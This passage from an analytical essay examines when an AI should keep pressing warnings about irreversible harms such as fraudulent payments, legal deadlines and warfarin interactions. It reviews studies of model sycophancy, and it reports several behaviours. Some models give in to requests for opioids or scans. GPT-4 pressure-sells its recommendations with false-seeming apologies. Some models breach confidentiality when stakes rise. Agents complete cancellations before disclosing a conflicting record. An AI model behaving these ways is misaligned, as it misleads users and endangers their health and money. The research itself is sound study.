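Text that stressed the possible loss and other people's behaviour reduced fraudulent payments by only 18%, and that effect was no longer significant when the fraud came third, after participants had seen the messages twice. The buttons kept working, and when the app combined them with warnings mainly on risky payments, only 1% of participants paid a fraudster who came third, compared with 18% in the ordinary app. Offering people an easy way out seems to help more than describing the danger again. An AI could do the same by offering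 to save the payment details and draft a message asking the seller for another day.

The buttons also put people off genuine payments, and how much that matters depends on how common fraud is. Suppose one in ten of the payments an AI questions is fraudulent, and the best version of the app would have the same effects outside the experiment. For every 1,000 payments questioned, it would stop 18 fraudulent ones and 63 genuine ones. That is probably worthwhile if people can make the genuine payments the next day. If only one in 1,000 were fraudulent, it would stop about 70 genuine payments and usually no fraudulent ones. The experiment may overstate the effect on genuine payments, because the researchers had told participants that some payments might be fake.

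Results from real banks are harder to interpret. National Australia Bank says that over six months its customers abandoned more than $195 million of payments after seeing real-time alerts, according to *Scam prevention*, a blog post by the fraud-detection company BioCatch. There was no comparison group, and some of the abandoned payments may have been genuine.

There is less evidence on holds that a bank imposes. Akesson and colleagues only offered people the chance to postpone, and Frontier evaluated the reimbursement rules, not the power to delay. Frontier found that the monthly value of transfer scams was about 21% lower in the year after reimbursement began than in 2023, but could not separate the effect of the rules from other causes. The fall may not have lasted, since Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports industry figures showing that losses to these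 scams rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. Some of that rise may come from older scams that victims were slow to notice, because the industry usually counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier counts it when it happened.

Warnings may also work better before people reach the payment screen. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025) suggests that by then, they may already be committed to the purchase and want to finish it. A chatbot could warn them earlier, for example if they ask about a bargain laptop an hour before opening their banking app.

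### Genuine payments and false urgency

Delaying a genuine payment can cost the customer money. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* describes a New Zealand customer who wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold. The bank held the payment while it checked for fraud, and the customer said he had to pay more because the exchange rate had changed. The ombudsman found that the bank had been entitled to check, but the customer accepted $1,500 for how the bank had explained the delays. In Britain, a bank that holds a payment must cover any resulting charges and interest, but the Financial Conduct Authority says this doesn't extend to wider losses such as a missed investment.

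Longer or broader holds would affect more people. When Malaysia considered a 72-hour cooling-off period, consumer and business groups warned that it could disrupt supplies and cash flow (Free Malaysia Today, *Consumer, business groups fear cooling-off period may cause disruption*, 2025). British holds should be much rarer. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee's official review of the plan, cites an estimate that 0.04% to 0.24% of payments raise a possible fraud alert. Frontier found limited evidence that stronger fraud controls had caused wider harm to consumers or businesses.

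An AI can avoid most of this damage by pressing for a check that takes minutes instead of a wait of days. A home buyer who has to pay a lawyer by noon can check by calling the lawyer's office, using the number on an earlier letter, and still pay on time.

The check has to be independent because fraudsters make their victims believe that waiting will cause the loss. The British consumer group Which? found that scammers create overwhelming urgency and coach victims past their bank's warnings. Victims often questioned the scammer or tried to check the story, but this didn't protect them. A user who says "I've checked, and it's fine" may have checked with the fraudster, so that assurance is weaker evidence about a payment than about a prescription.

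This makes it dangerous to apply the lesson of Bowles's case to every deadline. In the experiment, 17% of participants using the ordinary app paid the fake tax demand, which would have looked like a legal deadline. An AI can help the user tell a real demand from a fake one by having them confirm it through a channel the sender didn't supply. If the tax is really due, the user can see the bill by logging in to the tax authority's own website, which takes only a few minutes.

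### Treatment that can't wait

Whether to advise a patient to wait depends on how quickly the patient could get worse. In the pharmacist example, calling first was better than starting the antibiotic tonight as long as the delay did less than 8.8 units of harm. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a mild bladder infection does 0.2 units of harm for each hour without treatment. The patient could wait up to 44 hours for an answer, so a call to the clinic in the morning is soon enough. If a severe kidney infection does 4 units of harm an hour, the limit is a little over two hours. Real infections don't worsen at a steady rate, so it makes sense to leave a wide margin.

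The AI should therefore ask how soon the pharmacist can answer as well as how ill the patient is. If a pharmacy is open now, the patient can call before taking the first tablet. If the patient has a fever, shaking chills and back pain, and nobody will answer until Monday, the AI should press the patient to get urgent care instead of waiting to call. Staff there can treat the infection while limiting the risk of a bleed, by measuring the INR and choosing a different antibiotic if necessary.

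Starting the tablets tonight also commits the patient to less than it may seem, provided that someone has arranged an early blood test. The interaction with warfarin builds over several days, so the patient can still change the dose or the antibiotic when the result arrives. Waiting until Monday to treat a severe infection may leave the patient with fewer choices.

The AI's warning can create the opposite problem. After reading about bleeding, the patient might try to be careful and say, "I'll just skip the warfarin until I've finished the antibiotic." Skipping it removes the protection against clots, and warfarin takes several days to work fully again once restarted. The danger is usually greater for someone with a mechanical heart valve or a recent clot than for someone with an irregular heartbeat and no other problems. A doctor may lower the dose or pause it, but will then check the INR,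 while a patient who stops alone has no way to know how much protection is left.

The Philadelphia trial of the hard stop was ended because it delayed treatment with both the antibiotic and warfarin. "Hold off until you've checked" is dangerously vague when one drug is new and the patient already depends on the other. Unless the patient is bleeding or has other emergency symptoms, the AI should tell them not to stop warfarin on their own and to call the clinic today about both drugs. If the patient objects that stopping must be safer, the AI should maintain the warning against stopping as firmly as the one about bleeding.

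The table sets out what keeps the person's choices open in each case.

| Case | Lost by acting now | Lost by waiting | What the person could learn, and how soon | Act that preserves the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal deadline | Usually a fee and some preparation time | Possibly the whole claim or appeal | The exact deadline, often the same day; whether the case is worth pursuing, after filing | File by the earliest plausible date, and withdraw later if necessary |
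| Suspicious payment | Possibly all the money, especially in cryptocurrency | Usually little, but sometimes a good price or a purchase | Whether the recipient is genuine, often within minutes through an independent channel | Hold the payment until the check is done; if the money has gone, call the bank immediately |
| Urgent treatment | A raised risk of bleeding, which builds over days | The infection may spread, or a clot may form without warfarin | Whether another antibiotic would be safer, often within minutes; how this patient's clotting responds, within days | Get treatment promptly with a blood test arranged, and don't stop warfarin without medical advice |

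## Whether AI systems hold firm in the right cases

Telling a user to file early, hold a payment or keep taking warfarin helps only if the advice is right. An AI that presses harder over permanent harms also has to recognize which harms are permanent and distinguish an objection with some merit from mere pressure. Researchers have tested some of these abilities, usually one at a time and often in models that developers have since replaced.

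### How often medical advice goes seriously wrong

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI advice could seriously harm a patient if a doctor simply followed it. Physicians rated 4,249 possible responses, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, to 100 questions of the kind that Stanford doctors send to specialists. The current version tested 20 leading models and four medical AI tools in May and June 2026. The share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have been a severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was better than no advice.

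More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the AI left out something the patient needed. Firmness can't help with these, because the AI gave no warning to stand by. *IatroBench* (2026), which tested six models, found a similar pattern. On its scale of harm, GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful recommendations.

The first study may overstate the share of omissions, because its strict automated grader often counted advice as missing when the AI had only implied it. That seems fair for warnings, though, since a patient can easily miss an implied danger.

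In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, but wanted to continue with it. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose, in line with guidance for reactions that severe. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, recommended going ahead with precautions, citing her wishes and the lack of alternatives. A patient with no other treatment may have good reason to accept a serious risk. But her wish isn't evidence that the drug is safer for her, and an AI that defers to her should still tell her how dangerous another dose could be.

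These were puzzling cases that doctors had referred to specialists, so the error rates don't measure how often a chatbot's warning to a member of the public is right. Even so, they show that an AI can't assume it is right just because the subject is serious.

### Pressure for scans, antibiotics and opioids

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models give in when a patient keeps asking for something that medical guidelines advise against. The model played the doctor and had the guideline in its instructions. Over ten exchanges, a simulated emergency patient kept asking for a CT scan for a migraine-like headache, antibiotics for a probably viral sinus infection, or opioids for a strained back.

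The researchers ran 1,425 of these conversations with 19 models in October 2025. The models agreed to the scan in 44.0% of conversations, the antibiotics in 37.9% and the opioids in 27.2%. Agreement rates varied far more between models than between requests, as this selection shows.

| Model | Agreed to scan | Agreed to antibiotics | Agreed to opioids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
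| GPT-5 | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 48% | 32% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 60% | 12% |
| GPT-5 mini | 52% | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that models respond to how visible a harm is. Addiction and overdose are vivid and come soon, while the harms of an unnecessary scan, such as radiation and needless follow-up procedures, are delayed and uncertain. If this is right, models may apply a rule based on permanence poorly, because permanent harms can be hard to see. A dose of radiation cannot be undone, for example, and a cancer it caused would appear years later with nothing to connect it to the scan. A model that reacts to visible harm would also tend to drop warnings about hidden dangers like a rising INR.

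The researchers offer this only as a hypothesis, and other explanations fit just as well. A course of opioids probably does more harm on average than one head scan, so the models may be ranking the requests by expected loss, as they should. Developers may have trained them to be cautious about opioid requests, which would have little to do with weighing the harm to this patient. A scan also gathers information, so the models may treat it as a check, even though the guideline says there is little to learn.

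The experiment can't separate these explanations because it has only three requests, which differ in several ways. GPT-5 appears sensitive to visible harm, but GPT-5 mini gave in most often on opioids.

### What models do when the stakes rise

*ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, September 2026) varied the stakes more carefully. It used 144 scenarios about professionals in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each scenario had a version with minor consequences and one with grave consequences, but the professional's duty was the same in both. The study tested 12 models, from the older Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and scored how well their answers matched professional standards. The average score was 83.4% when the stakes were low and 93.7% when they were high.

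On average, these models behave better when the stakes are higher, but some fail badly on particular tasks. On honesty with patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% at high stakes and 8.8% at low stakes, because it tended to keep quiet about problems that seemed minor. On medical confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes rose. Gemma 3 27B scored 92.5% at low stakes and 30.0% at high stakes, although the danger was still too small to justify revealing the patient's information.

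Higher stakes apparently made the models more willing to disclose information, whether or not they should. That tendency would help an AI that needs to repeat a warning to the warfarin patient, but it might also lead the AI to tell a relative about the prescription.

Three language models did the scoring, and no practicing professional checked the standards. The average effect of the stakes was about the same with each model's scores. But one of the largest individual effects, a 78-point gap on keeping national security secrets, disappeared with one model's scores.

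An experiment on older models, *ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to addressing reversibility, though it was designed to study something else. Models acted as managers who could either meet a business goal by doing some harm or avoid the harm and miss the goal. All the models became more cautious when the harm would affect 15% of people instead of 5%. In a separate set of scenarios, the only damage was to cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, which is among the most reversible kinds of harm.

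Claude Sonnet 4 gave up its goal 96% of the time to protect people, but it also did so about 87% of the time when only furniture was at risk. GPT-4o met its goal in 97% of the furniture cases but avoided harm in only 44% of the cases where people were at risk. When asked directly, the models rated harms much as people did, so they went wrong in acting on those ratings. An AI may similarly rate a harm as easy to undo and still press the user about it as if it weren't. However, the comparison doesn't isolate reversibility, because injuring a person is worse than breaking a chair in almost every way.

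### What makes models yield

The strongest influence on whether a model yields seems to be how easily it can check what the user says. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (October 2026), Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues asked eight recent models 200 questions and then pressed them three times to accept a particular answer. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.3, had their extended reasoning switched off.

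| What the user pushed | Conversations in which the model ended up agreeing |
|---|---|
| A false answer about a well-established fact | 1.3% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that one clue disproves | 6.4% |
| A wrong puzzle answer that takes 4 to 16 clues to disprove | 29.7% |
| An exact figure for something nobody can know | 8.0% |
| One side of a disputed policy | 13.1% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

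The easy and hard questions used the same puzzles and clues, so the difference in how often models gave in comes from how much work it takes to check an answer. On the hard questions, models mostly gave in when they didn't know the answer. They gave in during 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve, compared with 3.5% for puzzles they could solve reliably. When Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna ran again with maximum reasoning, they solved nearly all the puzzles and never adopted a wrong answer.

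The style of pressure hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked slightly better than bad arguments or emotional appeals, and 84% of the models' final concessions had appeared right after the first push.

These results suggest that the warfarin patient's wording could affect whether the AI holds firm more than the danger does. If the patient says that the two drugs don't interact, the AI can check the claim against well-known facts and will probably hold firm. If the patient says "the doctor knows," the AI cannot work out by reasoning what the doctor has done. If the patient says "I'd rather take the chance," the AI may treat this as a personal choice and endorse it.

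An AI can accept such a choice without endorsing it, but models sometimes do both. In 53 of the 303 conversations where they offered crisis resources, they also endorsed the user's choice. More reasoning helped less with personal choices than with puzzles. With maximum reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5's rate of endorsing personal choices fell from 44% to 25%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at about 90%.

### Telling evidence from pressure

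*Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) looked more closely at medical objections, running 1.2 million trials on five open models released in 2024 and 2025. The models adopted a false claim 6.99% of the time when the user raised it to challenge their correct answer, and 2.53% of the time when it was in the user's first question. So an AI may be more likely to give in after it has issued a warning, which is when firmness matters.

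Models' odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high when the challenger claimed to be a physician as when the challenger was a layperson. Invented evidence made models more likely to accept a false claim in the first question, but less likely to accept one in a later challenge. Models gave in after 8.69% of challenges with no evidence, 6.63% with one fake source and 5.67% with several.

The written reasoning of two of the models suggests a cause. They devoted more of it to examining the user's claim and sources when the evidence arrived as a challenge. When more than 40% of the reasoning went into reconsidering their own answer, they gave in about 77% of the time. This is only a correlation, and a model already about to give in may write more about its own mistake.

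It is encouraging that models scrutinized the fake sources. But every challenge in the experiment was false, so a model that rejected them all would have earned a perfect score. *SycoEval-EM* has the same limitation. In real life a doctor's objection deserves some weight, and an experiment in which the doctor is always wrong can't show whether a model gives it too much. Models can also give real evidence too little weight, as Ma, Zou and colleagues found with small models.

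Law may be harder than medicine in this respect, because a legal claim depends on which authority applies and when. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about European Union law with supporting documents, some of which had been subtly altered, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect. The models relied too heavily on the altered documents, and were worse at telling useful sources from misleading ones than they were in medicine. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, perhaps because they follow the supplied documents more closely.

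The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models, mostly from 2025, so newer models may do better. Still, an AI with this weakness would probably have trusted the judge's order in Bowles's case and let the real deadline pass.

### When giving way does more good than harm

An AI should sometimes yield to an objection, because its answer may be wrong. Aamir and Bin Adil put trivia questions to eight small models released in 2024, objected to the answers without giving evidence, and counted how often right answers became wrong and wrong answers became right (*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, November 2026). Model sizes are given in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

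| Model | Right answers that became wrong | Wrong answers that became right | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 17.9% | 3.6% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 34.6% | 9.7% | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 31.9% | 33.3% | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 18.3% | 19.4% | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 15.1% | 22.9% | 0.7 |

Aamir and Bin Adil predicted that objections would do more damage than good at every model size, but the results for the larger models contradicted this. Even at a ratio of 1, objections can spoil more answers than they repair, because a model that is right nine times in ten has nine times as many right answers to lose as wrong ones to fix. At the rates for the 7-billion-parameter model, objecting to 100 such answers would spoil about 16 and repair about 2.

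With warnings, giving way to objections can remove more wrong answers than right ones, since most warnings may be false alarms. Suppose 100 patients receive a warning like the one in the pharmacist example, and 10 of the warnings are right. If the trivia rates for the 14-billion-parameter model carried over, it would drop about 1.5 right warnings and 21 wrong ones when patients objected. With the invented figures from that example, a patient in danger who doesn't call loses 87, and a patient who skips a needless call saves 1. Giving way would therefore lose about 131 and save about 21, assuming patients do whatever the AI finally recommends.

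If the patient could undo the harm for 5, a right warning would be worth only 4. The same pattern of giving way would then lose about 6 and still save 21. So an AI that gives way equally often in both situations does so too easily when the harm is permanent, even if giving way works well when the harm can be undone. This is a reason to make firmness depend on reversibility, but only if developers can make a model firmer in the permanent cases without making it ignore evidence.

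### Models that argue harder

A model can also fail by defending a conclusion it should give up. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When the consultants questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 added statistics in support of it. When they pushed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to try harder, but didn't change its conclusion. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider range of tactics, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch. The researchers found that it did this even when it was wrong.

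Some of the first response may have been reasonable, since a person who asks for a justification should get one. The apologies are more worrying, because they made GPT-4 sound as if it was giving way when it wasn't. An AI could do the same with the warfarin patient, thanking them for the correction and then repeating the warning with more figures, without finding out whether the clinic had booked a blood test.

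Walsh doesn't give the share of recommendations that were wrong, so it is hard to say how often GPT-4 insisted on a wrong answer. The result also seems to conflict with the finding that models yield when a claim is hard to check. Perhaps the results differ because many of the consultants were asking GPT-4 to defend its answer, while Yang and colleagues' users kept pushing their own answer, which the model could adopt.

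Newer models can be stubborn too, as Claude Opus 5 sometimes was in the test by Shapira and colleagues. If developers trained an AI to press harder over permanent harms and rewarded it only for holding its position, they might get more of the behavior the consultants saw.

The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking an AI's claims outside the conversation and having a second AI criticize its output. Wu and colleagues found some support for the second idea. Teams of models from different companies gave better medical advice than a model that reviewed its own work, although the benefit depended on having a strong model do the final review. An AI could get such a review before pressing a serious warning again. The second model would have no more information than the first about what the patient's doctor had arranged, but it might detect that the patient had already answered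 the question.

### An experiment on reversibility

None of these studies varies how reversible a harm is while holding its severity fixed, and no one appears to have published one that does. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026) comes closest. It tested 13 AI agents on some tasks in two versions, one with an irreversible instruction, such as canceling something, and one with a reversible instruction. The agents went ahead more often when the action was reversible, and they disclosed little to the user. In one kind of task with the irreversible instruction, Qwen3.5-27B often mentioned that a second record also matched the request, but only after it had made the cancellation.

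So agents do seem to respond to reversibility. But a mistaken cancellation is probably also worse than a mistake the user can reverse, and the comparison covered what agents do, not how they maintain a warning.

Severity is hard to hold fixed, because on the expected-loss view permanence is part of what makes a harm severe. A good experiment would therefore need two comparisons. In the first, the harm would be equally likely and start out the same, but last for different lengths of time. For example, the AI might warn that a drug could damage the user's hearing, which would return within three months in one version and never in the other. Expected loss and precaution both favor a firmer warning in the permanent version, so a model that warned equally firmly in both would be ignoring permanence.

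The second comparison would keep the total loss the same. The researchers would first ask people to rate how bad various outcomes are, taking account of how long they last, and then pair outcomes with equal ratings. A year of severe hearing loss that clears up might match a slight loss that lasts for life. If only expected loss matters, the AI should be equally firm about both. A model that pressed harder over the permanent one would be giving extra weight to permanence itself.

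Each scenario would have to specify what it would take to repair the harm. Waghmare and Sufi count a change as exactly reversible only if there is a full record of how things were, the person or agent responsible can restore them without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Their reviewer often disagreed with the draft ratings, so several people should rate the scenarios independently. The researchers should also include some permanent harms that appear at once and others that stay hidden for years, to test whether models respond to permanence or only to visible danger.

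After the warning, the user would reply in one of three ways: "It's fine," "The doctor knows," or evidence that settles the matter, such as a lower dose and a blood test on Thursday. The researchers would record the model's estimate of the probability of harm before and after the reply, and separately record which of the four steps of firmness it takes. Whether the harm is permanent should affect the step but not the probability. Good evidence should lower both, even when the harm is permanent.

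With 40 scenarios, four versions of each, three replies and ten runs, this would take 4,800 conversations per model, far fewer than the 1.2 million trials in the August study. In some scenarios, the AI's warning should be mistaken from the start, and the user should be able to show why. Otherwise, a model that never changes its position would again score best.
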